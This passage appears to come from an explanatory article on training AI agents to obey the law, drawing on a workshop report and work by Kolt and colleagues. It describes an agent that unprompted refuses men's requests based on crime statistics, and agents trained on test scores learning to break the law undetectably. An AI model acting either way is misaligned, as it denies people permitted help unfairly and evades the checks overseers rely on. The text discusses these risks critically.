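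Anthropic found that teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour improved its conduct in situations outside its training. The law offers plenty of such reasons, because judges usually explain their decisions. Training an AI on those explanations might work better than training it on bare prohibitions. However, according to the workshop report, published judgments often leave out parts of the reasoning behind them.

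Training an agent to follow the law could also produce new unspecified behaviour. In an example from the workshop report, an agent learns that men commit more violent crimes than women and, without being told to, starts refusing requests from men that it would accept from women. The agent might then be breaking anti-discrimination law, even though its developers trained it to obey the law.

A regulator could write "obey the criminal law" in a single line, but could test an agent only in situations that someone had thought of. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who train for high scores on such tests may inadvertently teach their systems to break the law in ways that are hard to detect. They recommend also having people test for cases that the standard tests miss. They also insist that designing an agent to follow the law must not release its developer or user from liability. If a law-abiding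 agent deletes a hospital's records by mistake, the patients will still need someone to compensate them.
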